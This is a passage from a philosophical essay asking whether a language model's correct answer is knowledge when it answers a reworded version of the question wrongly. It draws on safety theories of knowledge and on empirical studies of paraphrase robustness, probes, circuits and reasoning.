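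Pritchard treats this case like the coin toss about 2+2, counting against safety any false belief that Mathema could easily have formed in response to the same stimuli. Her calculator could easily have shown 157, so her belief is unsafe. A model that answers 156 to "What is 12 × 13?" and 146 to "Multiply 12 by 13" looks like a similar case. The comparison is imperfect because Mathema presses the same keys each time, while the model receives different tokens. If those are different stimuli, the basis for the model's two answers may differ too.

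Question-relative safety gives the same verdict, provided that a question is more than a partition of the possible worlds. If questions were only partitions, all arithmetic questions would be the same question, and a wrong answer to 7 × 8 would count against the safety of a right answer to 12 × 13. Ball allows a finer-grained account by saying that questions either are partitions or determine them.

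In mathematics, too, a model can answer every paraphrase correctly and still have a fault. *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, by Roland and Cogburn, gives the example of Sam's calculator, which classifies every number as prime. A model with the same fault would correctly answer "yes" to every paraphrase of "Is 131,071 prime?", and only a question about a number that isn't prime would expose it. If the salient question is which numbers are prime, a test of the answer's safety has to change the number as well as the wording. Tests such as GSM-Symbolic would then bear on safety after all.

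Roland and Cogburn then add a benevolent demon, who makes sure the broken calculator shows only correct answers. Sam can no longer easily form a false belief about any number, so his belief meets even the wide condition, although the calculator is still broken. Their later paper, *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024), argues that Pritchard's repair fails and that also requiring knowledge to come from ability does not help. The demon is an objection to the idea that a safe true belief must be knowledge, but the argument about the failed paraphrase relies only on the converse, that knowledge must be safe.

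### Widening safety too far

A more serious problem for that argument is that a wide condition may rule out things people plainly know. Zhao discusses a case by Sven Bernecker in which Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar how a match ended, and he tells her it was a draw, which he knows. The customers there are reliable about who won but often wrong about the score, and this one could easily have given her a score instead. She might then have believed it was 1–1 when it was 2–2. Surely Mia knows the match was a draw, even though she could easily have formed a false belief about how it ended.

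The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose a model answers "1910" when asked when Mark Twain died, and "20 April 1910" when asked a paraphrase. Twain died on 21 April, so the second answer is false. If "When did Mark Twain die?" is the salient question, the model has given a false answer, and its belief about the year looks unsafe. But the mistake about the day gives no reason to doubt that the model knows the year.

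As Zhao notes, a safety theorist can reply that the exact score answers a different question from whether the match was a draw. Similarly, "1910" answers the question of the year, which the false date still gets right. A paraphrase test can apply this idea by counting a false answer against the original only if the two answers cannot both be true. "Canberra" and "Sydney" cannot both be true for a country with one capital.

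Zhao argues from two cases that no way of choosing the relevant propositions will work. In one, Roger asks his friend Novak, who works for MI6, whether the service secretly keeps brains in vats. Novak is reliable on every other topic, but he wrongly thinks that it does. To hide this, he says that it doesn't. Roger believes him, but his belief is true only because Novak's lie cancels out his mistake, so Roger does not know. Yet Roger could not easily have believed anything false about the vats. His belief is unsafe only if we count a different false belief that he could easily have formed, that Novak believes what he says.

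In the other case, which Zhao adapts from Jennifer Lackey, a creationist named Stella teaches evolution accurately from reliable sources, and her school makes her say she believes it. Her students learn from her that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and most philosophers agree that they know it. But they could easily have come to believe, falsely, that Stella believes it too. If false beliefs about the speaker count against safety, the students' belief is unsafe and they don't know it. If such beliefs don't count, Roger's belief is safe.

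For Zhao, this is a dilemma because safety is supposed to exclude lucky beliefs without excluding knowledge. Question-relative safety treats what Novak or Stella believes as a separate question, so it gives the right result for the students but leaves Roger's luck unexplained. That is a weakness in a theory of luck, but it does little harm to the argument about paraphrases. A condition that counts Roger's belief as safe is too lenient, whereas the argument would be threatened if the condition were too strict. Ball also does not claim that safety is sufficient for knowledge.

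### How many failures a safe belief allows

Even if the false answer to the paraphrase counts, one such answer may not make the belief unsafe. For Sosa and Williamson, a single false answer is enough if the case is close, but Pritchard's rule is graded because he thinks luck comes in degrees. In an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone is lucky if a sniper's bullet misses by a metre and luckier if it misses by a centimetre. Similarly, Pritchard tolerates an error more the more remote it is.

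Three hypothetical models answer the same question in ten wordings, including the one the user typed, which all three answer correctly. The table uses the question-relative version of safety, and strict accuracy is 1 only if every answer is right.

| Record | Strict accuracy | No tolerance for error | Pritchard's graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten right | 1 | No breach found | No breach found |
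| Eight right, two wrong | 0 | Unsafe if either wrong answer is in a close case | Unsafe if either is in a very close case, and otherwise debatable |
| Eight right, two abstentions | 0 | No breach found | No breach found |

Although one failure can show that a belief is unsafe, no number of right answers can prove it safe, because any finite test covers only some of the wordings the user might have chosen. A model that fails on one ordinary wording in ten would still have about a 35% chance of getting ten randomly chosen wordings right.

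For the model with two wrong answers, it matters which wordings it got wrong. If one of them was "Which city is Australia's capital?", the error is about as close as possible, and the belief is unsafe under both rules. If both were contrived, such as "Of Australia, the capital is which city?", someone who tolerates no error must decide whether these wordings are close at all. Under Pritchard's rule, they could be close enough to count against the belief's safety but not close enough to make it unsafe by themselves.

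The graded rule then depends on what share of nearby worlds is enough. Pritchard's definition requires a true belief in "most" nearby worlds, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also explains this as "nearly all" of the less close ones. Eight in ten counts as most, but hardly as nearly all. The share of tested wordings answered correctly is also a poor measure of the share of nearby worlds where the belief is true, since researchers can include as many odd wordings as they like.

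### Why an abstention is different

Only a false belief violates safety, and a model that replies "I don't know" has not expressed one. The woman at the clock might likewise have been looking out of the window and formed no belief about the time. The third model's two abstentions therefore do not make its belief unsafe, although strict accuracy gives that model the same score as the one with two wrong answers. A measure closer to safety would take the questions a model answers correctly in the user's wording and calculate the share for which it gives no false answer to any paraphrase.

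Not every refusal is harmless, however. "Australia has no official capital" names no city but is still a false claim about the same matter. The case is harder when a model names a city that doesn't exist, such as "Canbourne", because on some views of language a sentence containing an empty name is neither true nor false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawthorne would still count such a belief against knowledge because it is a failed attempt at a true belief, while the main safety theorists do not discuss the matter.

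If abstentions are exempt, a model that answers "Canberra" to one wording and abstains on the other nine meets the condition as well as a model that gives ten right answers. We might hesitate to say that it knows the capital when it can hardly ever produce the answer, though people also know things they can't always recall, such as a name they remember only when the question is put a certain way. The model's grasp of the fact may be deficient, but not because it risks believing something false.

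### Small failure rates and many wordings

If one close failure is enough, very few correct answers may be safe. Suppose that a model gives a false answer to 2% of the ordinary wordings of a question, and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure among $n$ wordings is

$$1-0.98^{\,n}$$

| Wordings | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
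| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

Five ways of opening a question, five ways of phrasing the rest and four ways of ending it give a hundred wordings, most of which somebody might easily type. If failing on just one of them meant that a model didn't know the answer, a model that is right 98% of the time would know the answers to very few of the questions it gets right.

The assumption of independence makes this result look worse than it is. Failures often cluster on the same questions, as DeepSeek-V3's did in the tests by Yu and colleagues. In the extreme case, all of a model's failures would be on two questions in every hundred. But with moderate clustering, many questions would still have at least one wording that the model gets wrong.

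The 87% figure is the chance that at least one of the hundred wordings fails. A user who picks one of the hundred at random has a 2% chance of getting a false answer, the same as with a list of five. A theory that tolerates no error in any close case makes knowledge depend on whether any wording fails, but most users would care much more about the 2%.

Pritchard's graded rule reduces the threat but doesn't remove it. Suppose ten of the hundred wordings are very close and the other ninety less so. The chance that at least one of the closest ten fails is 18%, and only a failure in that group is certain to make the belief unsafe. We would expect about two of the other ninety to fail, which the rule can allow.

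Human knowledge faces a similar threat. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, imagine many people who have each just dropped a marble and believe that it will land on the floor. According to quantum mechanics, each marble has a tiny chance of passing through the floor. With enough marbles, at least one will very likely do so. If every event with a high chance of occurring does occur in some close world, then at least one of these people is wrong in some close world.

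The people dropping marbles are all in the same position, so it would be arbitrary to say that some of them know and others don't. But if none of them knows, then whether you know where your marble will land depends on how many strangers are dropping theirs. Likewise, if a hundred users each asked about Australia in different words, whether the model knew the answer it gave to the first user would depend on how many others asked.

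Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider three ways a safety theorist could avoid the problem, each of which has a counterpart for prompts. The theorist could tolerate false belief in a few close worlds, judge closeness relative to a particular person or belief, or deny that a high chance of error implies an error in a close world.

### Weighting wordings by likelihood

The natural way to tolerate a few failures is to weight each wording by how likely the user was to choose it. Let $\pi(w)$ be the probability of wording $w$, and let $e(w)$ be 1 if the model answers it falsely and 0 otherwise. The risk of a false answer is

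$$r=\sum_w \pi(w)\,e(w)$$

Suppose there are three wordings, with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. A model that fails only on the rarest has a risk of 1%, while one that fails only on the second has a risk of 39%, although both get two wordings out of three right. If a belief is safe whenever its risk is below, say, 5%, then a failure on one rare wording doesn't make a correct answer unsafe, and finding more such failures hardly matters. This also seems to fit the idea that nobody could easily have typed a very contrived prompt.

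A weighted rule allows risks below its threshold, so it implies that people can know from the odds alone that their lottery tickets have lost, which most philosophers deny. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio suggest that this implication might be welcome, because it is hard to explain why lottery beliefs are not knowledge when many ordinary beliefs run similar risks. Priest (2022), in *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability*, explains the lottery differently and argues that closeness of worlds has no advantage over probability. If that is right, weighting is as defensible as counting close worlds.

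Small risks also add up. If a model answers fifty questions with an independent 2% risk of error on each, the chance that all fifty answers are true is only 36%. On the weighted rule, the model could know each answer without knowing that they are all true. Because the rule tolerates errors in a few close worlds, even a simple inference from two known premises may not yield knowledge. Someone may know that the capital is Canberra, and know that if it is, she should book a flight there, and still not know that she should book the flight.

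A weighted test may also allow the kind of luck that safety was supposed to exclude. In an example that Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio adapt, a woman is about to strike a dry match of a brand that has always lit for her, and she believes it will light. It does, but because of a rare burst of radiation rather than friction. Her belief is true in most close worlds, where the match lights in the normal way, but in this one it seems true only by luck. A model could likewise reach a correct answer by a fluke and still pass a weighted test because it does well on most other wordings.

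### Judging closeness for one user

The second escape is to consider only how this user could easily have worded the question, regardless of how many other people ask about Australia or in what words. The correct answer is then safe unless this user could easily have typed a wording that fails, so it may be safe for a user who copies questions from a printed list and unsafe for one who composes them freely.

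Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio take this approach seriously, especially when it is applied to a single belief, but they expect that it would still prevent people from combining many things they know. For language models, it also has the awkward result that a model could give the same answer to the same prompt in two conversations but know it in only one, just because the users' habits differ. This may be tolerable, because safety theorists already accept that knowledge can depend on surroundings the believer is unaware of. But it means that a benchmark score cannot show whether a model knew the answer it gave to a particular person.

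### Safety without probability

Williamson takes the third way out and denies that safety is a matter of probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument from the ordinary meaning of "safe". Someone who was shot was not safe from being shot, even if her risk was small. And if she was safe from being shot by each person who might have shot her, she was safe from being shot, whereas many small risks can add up to a large one. Being safe therefore seems to mean being in no danger at all.

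On this view, a 2% failure rate does not imply that a failure occurs in a close world. An event can have some chance of happening, even a high one, without happening in any close world. This applies even to the event of at least one failure among a hundred. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object that this separates safety from ordinary ideas of danger. If a washing machine has a high chance of breaking down, it is hard to deny that it could easily break.

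This dispute concerns failures that we infer from a rate, which differ from a failure that a test has found. With greedy decoding and no noise, whether a model answers a given wording correctly is not a matter of chance, so the 2% describes only our ignorance of which wordings fail. Once we know that "Which city is Australia's capital?" produces "Sydney", we know the model would have given that answer if the user had typed those words. The only uncertainty is how easily the user could have typed them. A user could very easily have typed wording that ordinary, so the correct answer is unsafe under both Williamson's strict rule and Pritchard's graded one.

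## Whether a new wording changes the basis of the answer

The case against the model holds only if it answers both wordings on the same basis. Errors made on a different basis don't count against safety, which is why the passer-by's slow watch didn't make the woman's belief from the working clock unsafe. A defender of the model can therefore accept that a user could easily have typed "Which city is Australia's capital?", and that the model would have answered "Sydney". The defender can reply that the new wording would have set off a different process, whose failure gives no reason to doubt the process that produced "Canberra".

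### The generality problem

We can describe how someone formed a belief in more or less detail. We could say that the woman at the clock used her eyes, that she read a clock, or that she read this particular clock at noon. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such descriptions the generality problem. It was first raised for theories that explain knowledge by the reliability of the process behind a belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson accepts that the problem also applies to safety.

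The table applies four descriptions to a model that answers "Canberra" with greedy decoding. The table uses Pritchard's version of safety, which counts any false belief formed on the same basis.

| Description of the basis | Errors that count against "Canberra" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Running this model | Any false answer it could easily have given to anything | Almost nothing is known |
| Answering a question about a capital city | "Sydney" for Australia, "Salzburg" for Austria | Unsafe if any such error is close |
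| Answering the question of what Australia's capital is | "Sydney" | Unsafe if the failing wording is close |
| Answering this exact string | None | Safe |

Every model gets something wrong, so on the broadest description of the basis, a model knows hardly anything. Question-relative safety reduces this problem because it excludes "Salzburg" however broad the basis is. It doesn't help when the description is too narrow. With greedy decoding and no noise, the same string always produces the same answer, and Australia's capital is the same in all the nearby worlds. So on the narrowest description, no correct answer of this kind could easily have been false.

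That makes safety far too easy to achieve. Suppose a program answers "Canberra" whenever a prompt has an odd number of characters and "Sydney" whenever it has an even number. "What is the capital of Australia?" has 33 characters and "Which city is Australia's capital?" has 34, so the program gives the same two answers as the model. It obviously doesn't know the capital, yet on the narrowest description its correct answer is safe. (With sampling, even this description wouldn't help, because the same string could produce "Sydney" on another run.)

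Zhao describes the same difficulty for safety in general. If we define a belief's basis narrowly, lucky beliefs may count as safe, but if we define it broadly, it becomes very difficult to know anything.

### The dachshund and the wolf

Williamson prefers narrow bases. Suppose someone sees a dachshund and believes it is a dog, but would also have taken a wolf for a dog. If her basis is looking at an animal, her possible mistake about a wolf counts against her belief about the dachshund. Williamson holds that, other things being equal, seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf are different bases. This seems right, since a dachshund looks very little like a wolf.

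He draws similarly fine distinctions elsewhere. Inferring that two people are married from their wedding rings involves two different bases if only one of them reliably wears the ring. The encyclopedia explains part of the motivation with an example. Someone looks at a pencil on a desk while walking slowly backwards, until it is a blur and any belief about it is a guess. If looking from close up and from far away were the same basis, her mistakes at a distance would mean that she didn't know there was a pencil when she stood beside it.

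A paraphrase asks the same question as the user's wording, so it is more like the same dachshund seen from the other side than like the wolf. The defender can say that the user's wording is the dachshund and the paraphrase is the wolf, but a wolf is a different animal, and the right answer about it is different. The pencil case also has an independent explanation, which is that eyesight gets worse with distance. An instruction to fetch a "cackleberry" may be less clear than one to fetch an egg, but "Which city is Australia's capital?" is as clear as the original.

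Defining bases narrowly doesn't protect the model on Williamson's view. Two ordinary wordings would presumably give it two close bases, and he counts errors on close bases too. The defence works better for Sosa and Pritchard, who don't count those errors.

### Choosing a description without looking at the verdict

Zhao shows how easily a safety theorist can redescribe a basis to avoid a counterexample. Mia's belief that the match was a draw looked unsafe because the customer who told her could easily have given a wrong score. A theorist can reply that her basis was the customer's testimony that the match was a draw, rather than the customer's testimony in general. She could not easily have believed a wrong score on that basis. Zhao doubts that such exchanges are fruitful while the generality problem remains unsolved.

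The same move for a language model would include the answer in the basis. A basis described as "producing the answer 'Canberra'" can never lead to "Sydney", so the correct answer would be safe whatever else the model did.

Some restrictions would make it harder to dismiss a failed paraphrase as having a different basis. Researchers could describe the basis before they know which wordings fail, as Vardi and Sedoc require for their variations. They could also treat failed and successful paraphrases alike. If a failed paraphrase has its own basis, so does a successful one, and then nine correct answers to other wordings are no evidence that the first was safe. Most importantly, researchers who claim that two bases differ should identify some difference in how the answers were produced, apart from the wording and the result. There is no such difference in the program that counts characters, because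 it applies one rule to both prompts.

Nozick would add that the believer must be able to tell the two methods apart. Williamson and Pritchard reject this requirement, Pritchard because people can be mistaken about which method they are using. A model's own account of how it reached an answer would not be decisive either, so the evidence has to come from testing its behaviour and examining its internal processes.

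### Three explanations of a flip

There are at least three ways to explain why a model answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to another.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it implies for safety |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer was tied to a memorised phrasing | The model does best on wordings close to its training text | The bases may differ, but the model may not have understood the question |
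| The model stored the fact, but the new words failed to retrieve it | The fact shows up in other ways, for example when the model completes familiar text or picks from a list | An abstention is harmless, but a false answer counts if recalling and guessing are one basis |
| The words triggered another line of reasoning | The intermediate steps differ, and changing them changes the answer | The bases probably differ, though Williamson may still count the error if they are close |

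If a model has memorised the wording of a question, a defender can argue that its failure on a paraphrase doesn't show that its original answer was unsafe. But the more plausible it is that the model was only repeating a phrase, the less its correct answer looks like a belief about the subject. A pupil might learn from an answer key to respond "Canberra" to "What is the capital of Australia?" without understanding the question or the answer. Because the key is correct, her response could not easily have been wrong, and she fails on a paraphrase because she has no key for it, but she still doesn't know what the capital of Australia is.

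Failed retrieval is harder to judge. If someone who can't remember a name makes a guess and can tell that she is guessing, her guesses and her memories plausibly have different bases. The case for two bases is weaker for a model that gives "Sydney" exactly as it would give a remembered fact.

### Memorised wording and contaminated tests

A test is contaminated when its questions, often with their answers, were in the model's training data. Rewording the questions is a common check for contamination, because a model that has memorised them should do worse when the wording changes. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, rewording changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which is evidence against memorisation as the whole explanation.

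The models' average scores on factual questions also suggest that they had not widely memorised the test questions. On TruthfulQA, eight of the 13 models scored higher on the original wordings than on the average over all wordings, and five scored lower. The mean advantage of the original wordings, calculated from the study's results, was about 0.6 points on TruthfulQA and about 0.7 on SimpleQA. Widespread memorisation should have produced a larger and more regular advantage. The original wordings did have a regular advantage on GSM8K, but faulty paraphrases could explain it as well as memorisation could.

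However, this evidence concerns only memorised test questions. Training text contains facts in many other phrasings, and a paraphrase may be closer to one of them than the test question is. If memory is tied to particular phrases, a paraphrase could therefore change an answer from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong.

A better test would compare wordings by how close they are to the text a model learned from. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested facts from Wikipedia, which is very likely to be in a model's training data. They wrote one version of each question close to the article's wording and another in more natural language. They ran 104 statistical tests across 13 models and found no significant effect of phrasing. This is evidence against the idea that answers generally depend on the source's wording. But the tests compared overall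 distributions of performance, so gains on some facts could have cancelled losses on others.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues designed their study to separate facts a model has never learned ("empty shelves") from facts it fails to retrieve ("lost keys"). For each of 2,150 facts, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question. They counted a fact as encoded, meaning stored somewhere in the model, if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct.

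Under a stricter standard, the model counted as knowing a fact only if it passed the same threshold on four separate questions without the article. Two asked for the fact in the article's direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two asked for it in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning the strongest models failed to recall 26–34% of them. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

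This is good evidence that when a model answers wrongly, it has often stored the fact. It is weaker evidence about paraphrases, because a reverse question has a different answer from the direct one, and a model could fail the standard on reverse questions alone. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Given a list of options, models did no worse on the reverse questions, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce. They may also have inferred some answers from the surrounding article, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

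The retrieval explanation fits these results best, but it doesn't settle whether "Canberra" was safe. If the model has stored the fact and still says "Sydney", it has given a false answer to the same question. The defender needs to show that "Sydney" came from something other than an attempt to recall the capital.

### Different routes inside the model

Researchers can look for such a difference inside the network. An influential theory holds that a few of a model's neurons, the units in its network, store each fact. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this theory with ParaRel's rewordings. For each wording of a fact, they identified the neurons most responsible for the answer, then calculated what share of these neurons appeared for more than one wording.

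In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of the facts fell below Chen and colleagues' threshold for consistency under all three methods of identifying neurons. The average consistency of facts below the threshold was only about 3%. When the researchers erased the neurons they had found for one wording of such a fact, the success score was 0.34 for that wording and 0.04 for the others. For the more consistent facts, the corresponding scores were 0.28 and 0.30.

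This looks like strong support for the defender, but it may prove too much. Even the more consistent facts had less than a fifth of their neurons in common across wordings. If different neurons meant a different basis, almost every rewording would create a new one, even when the model answered the same way, so each exact string would nearly be its own basis.

Studies of circuits find more overlap. A circuit is a set of connected components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits in two models that rated texts. In one task, the connections in the circuits for the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the data with the same instruction overlapped by 65–70%, so rewording the instruction changed the circuit no more than changing the examples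 did.

By contrast, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that two very small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, use different circuits for different templates of the same task. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that the circuits derived from paraphrases of one randomly chosen prompt differed but all shared 66 connections, out of the 500 allowed in each. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which studies how models represent concepts such as toxicity, also describes circuits that share a core but differ at the edges.

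A model often uses some of the same computation to answer two wordings of a question, but nothing in the network determines how much must be shared for the two answers to have the same basis. Williamson's idea that bases can be more or less close fits this evidence better than classing them strictly as the same or different.

A model can favour the correct answer partway through its calculation and still give a wrong one. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five versions of an instruction to count repeated tokens. The correct count was 10. The model answered 14 to the original instruction, 8 to two rewordings and 10 to the other two. The researchers also read off the number the model favoured just before the network's 26th layer. It was 10 under both the original instruction and a "how many" version, but the model went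 on to answer 14 to the first and 10 to the second.

Yu and colleagues give a similar example for a factual question. With the original wording, the model increasingly favoured the correct answer in its later layers, but with the paraphrase it shifted to the wrong one.

In both examples the new wording changed what happened inside the model, but part of that change was the model making an error. A basis cannot be defined by success alone, because if "recalling the capital correctly" and "recalling it incorrectly" were different bases, no error would ever count against a correct answer.

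### Whether internal signals of truth survive rewording

Researchers also use probes, small classifiers meant to tell true statements from false ones based on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The usual score, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If the new wording merely prevents retrieval, a probe might still find a signal for "Canberra" when the model says "Sydney", but if the answer was tied to a phrase, the signal should fade as the phrase changes.

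Probes seem to find information that a model's answers miss. In *Inside-Out* (2025), which tested three models, ranking possible answers by internal signals revealed more knowledge than any method based on outputs, by 40% on average. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether truth probes could be relying on wording. Wording alone predicted truth at close to chance on most of the datasets. A method given only the words scored 0.49 when trained on statements comparing numbers and tested on statements about Spanish translations, while probes of two models scored 0.97 on the same test. The probes transferred much less well between some other datasets.

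In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) present the most direct challenge to the idea that models have stable knowledge. They tested ten models from four families on true and false statements, then altered the statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, unusual word order, negation, or translation into French or Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by how poorly the model predicted its words. They also trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score could not be due simply to using an old probe on new text.

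Probes of Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements. The scores fell as the statements became less familiar, and this pattern appeared across models and datasets, even for questions the model had answered correctly. Translation weakened the signal without making the text measurably less familiar, while negation had little effect on one of the main probes.

Haller and colleagues conclude that brittle internal knowledge probably plays a key role in brittle performance. If so, some failures on reworded questions involve more than failed retrieval. But they didn't test ordinary paraphrases, because it is hard to generate paraphrases that keep the meaning but are unfamiliar enough. They used strange word orders similar to "Of Australia, the capital is which city?", which few users would type, so their results provide little evidence about how models handle an ordinary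 rewording such as "Which city is Australia's capital?"

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much more stable signal. A probe of Qwen2-7B, trained on answers in their original wording, scored 0.926 on paraphrased answers to questions it had not seen. But this was an easier test, because the paraphrases came from a few templates and reworded the answers rather than the questions.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) reworded the questions, and the signal that separated models trained on correct answers from models trained on incorrect ones fell almost to chance. An ordinary model may use a different signal to distinguish true from false.

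A weak probe reading doesn't prove that the information is gone, either. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes of early layers, trained on plain statements, got almost all negated statements backwards, while probes of middle layers handled them well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise warns that a below-chance reading alone does not show that truth was lost. A more decisive experiment would take questions that a model answers differently under two ordinary wordings and probe several layers for the correct answer under each wording.

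### Step-by-step reasoning as a basis

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to show the basis of the answer. A model might reason that Australia chose a site between Sydney and Melbourne for its capital, and so answer "Canberra". If the question is reworded, it might reason that capitals are usually the largest cities and answer "Sydney". These look like two different bases, like reading a clock and asking a passer-by for the time.

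But reasoning text can improve a model's answers without giving reasons for them. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions that mostly need no working out. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, compared with answering directly. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so part of the benefit came from the extra computation.

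The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues took the related facts that the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the remaining short list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. False facts in the reasoning also made a false final answer more likely. Recalling related facts seems to help the model retrieve the answer, as it helps people when a name is on the tip of the tongue. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) suggests that the right reasoning for recall is whatever elicits the memory, even if it is neither deductive nor readable.

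Reasoning that derives an answer from other facts is a different basis from recalling the answer directly. Reasoning that only helps a model recall the answer is not clearly a different basis, since someone who remembers a name by going through the alphabet still remembers it. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most a fifth of those they had not encoded. At least for simple facts, most of the benefit of reasoning seems to come from better recall.

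A fair paraphrase test should switch reasoning on for both wordings or off for both. With reasoning on, the two reasoning texts will nearly always differ somewhere, and counting every difference as a new basis would bring back the narrowest description. To check whether a difference matters, researchers could give the model the original question together with the reasoning it wrote for the paraphrase. If it now answers "Sydney", the error came from the reasoning. If it still answers "Canberra", the new wording must have affected the answer in some other way.

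Suppose the reasoning did produce the error. The defender can then say that the model was lucky only in its evidence, like the woman who overheard her colleague on the phone, because the user's wording happened to lead it to a good line of reasoning. This defence is plausible only if that line of reasoning could not easily have ended in a false answer. A model that sometimes starts from the fact that the capital lies between Sydney and Melbourne, and still concludes that the capital is Sydney, would fail even on its best basis.

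## Other verdicts on an answer that holds in some wordings only

Suppose both wordings lead the model to answer on the same basis, so that its belief about Canberra fails question-relative safety. It still doesn't follow that the model has a true belief that falls short of knowledge. The model may have no belief about Australia's capital, it may know the capital despite its mistake, or the choice between "knows" and "doesn't know" may be too crude.

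### There was no belief

Someone who believes that Canberra is Australia's capital should say so however a friend words the question. If a model gives that answer for only some wordings, it may be responding to the particular words without believing the answer. On this view, if knowledge requires belief, the model doesn't know the capital because it has no belief about it, not because its belief is unsafe.

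Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give four standards for deciding whether a model has something like beliefs. They look inside the network, because a model's behaviour tells us less than a person's does and researchers can inspect all of its calculations. An internal representation of truth is belief-like to the extent that it meets these standards:

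- **Accuracy:** it marks mostly true statements as true, on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and gives the same verdict on sentences with the same meaning, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output, so that altering the representation makes the answers worse.

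A model that answers "Canberra" under one wording and "Sydney" under another seems to fail on coherence, though one lapse doesn't settle the matter, because coherence comes in degrees for people as well as models. The standard also applies to the model's internal representation, not directly to its answer. A probe might find that the model represents "Canberra is the capital" as true under both wordings, even though it says "Sydney" under one of them. The representation would then be coherent, and the doubt would be about whether the model uses it to answer.

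Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity too, from Marks and Tegmark, who found that models seem to represent truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a partly practical standard, because better tools might find a single pattern where current ones find several.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested consistency under paraphrase in models with only about 100 million weights. The models gave the same answer to 69.5% of paraphrase pairs in a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia, and to 25.8% in a second set built from a database of facts. When the answer to the main wording was correct, consistency was higher, at 91.8% and 37.2% respectively. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities to only a limited extent.

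The second set probably makes the models look worse than they were. One question is which award Mary Good received, and it has several correct answers, so a model could name different awards in response to two wordings and be right both times. Elazar and colleagues avoided this by measuring consistency only where there was one right answer. Some paraphrases also changed the person's name, from "Mary Good" to "Mary Lowe Good", which raises Frege's puzzle about two names for one person.

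Evidence from current models supports the sceptic less. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. For each case they gave the model 16 prompts, in some asking how likely the outcome was and in others asking for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at stated odds.

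They then assumed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $a$, the formula was

$$\log\frac{P(a=1\mid z)}{1-P(a=1\mid z)}=\alpha+\beta\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each prompt and $\beta$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes a "yes" more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of responses in the right order, where guessing would manage 50%. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. In the best models, simply asking for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive value of $z$.

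This is good evidence against the claim that no language model has anything worth calling a belief. It is weaker evidence about whether a model has a belief about the capital of Australia, because the 16 prompts were for different estimates and decisions and contained most of the relevant information. A model could reason coherently about a patient whose records it has just read and still have no settled view on a fact it must recall. The result also fits a compromise in which the model believes to a degree of about 0.6 that Canberra is the capital, and a change of wording can change its answer.

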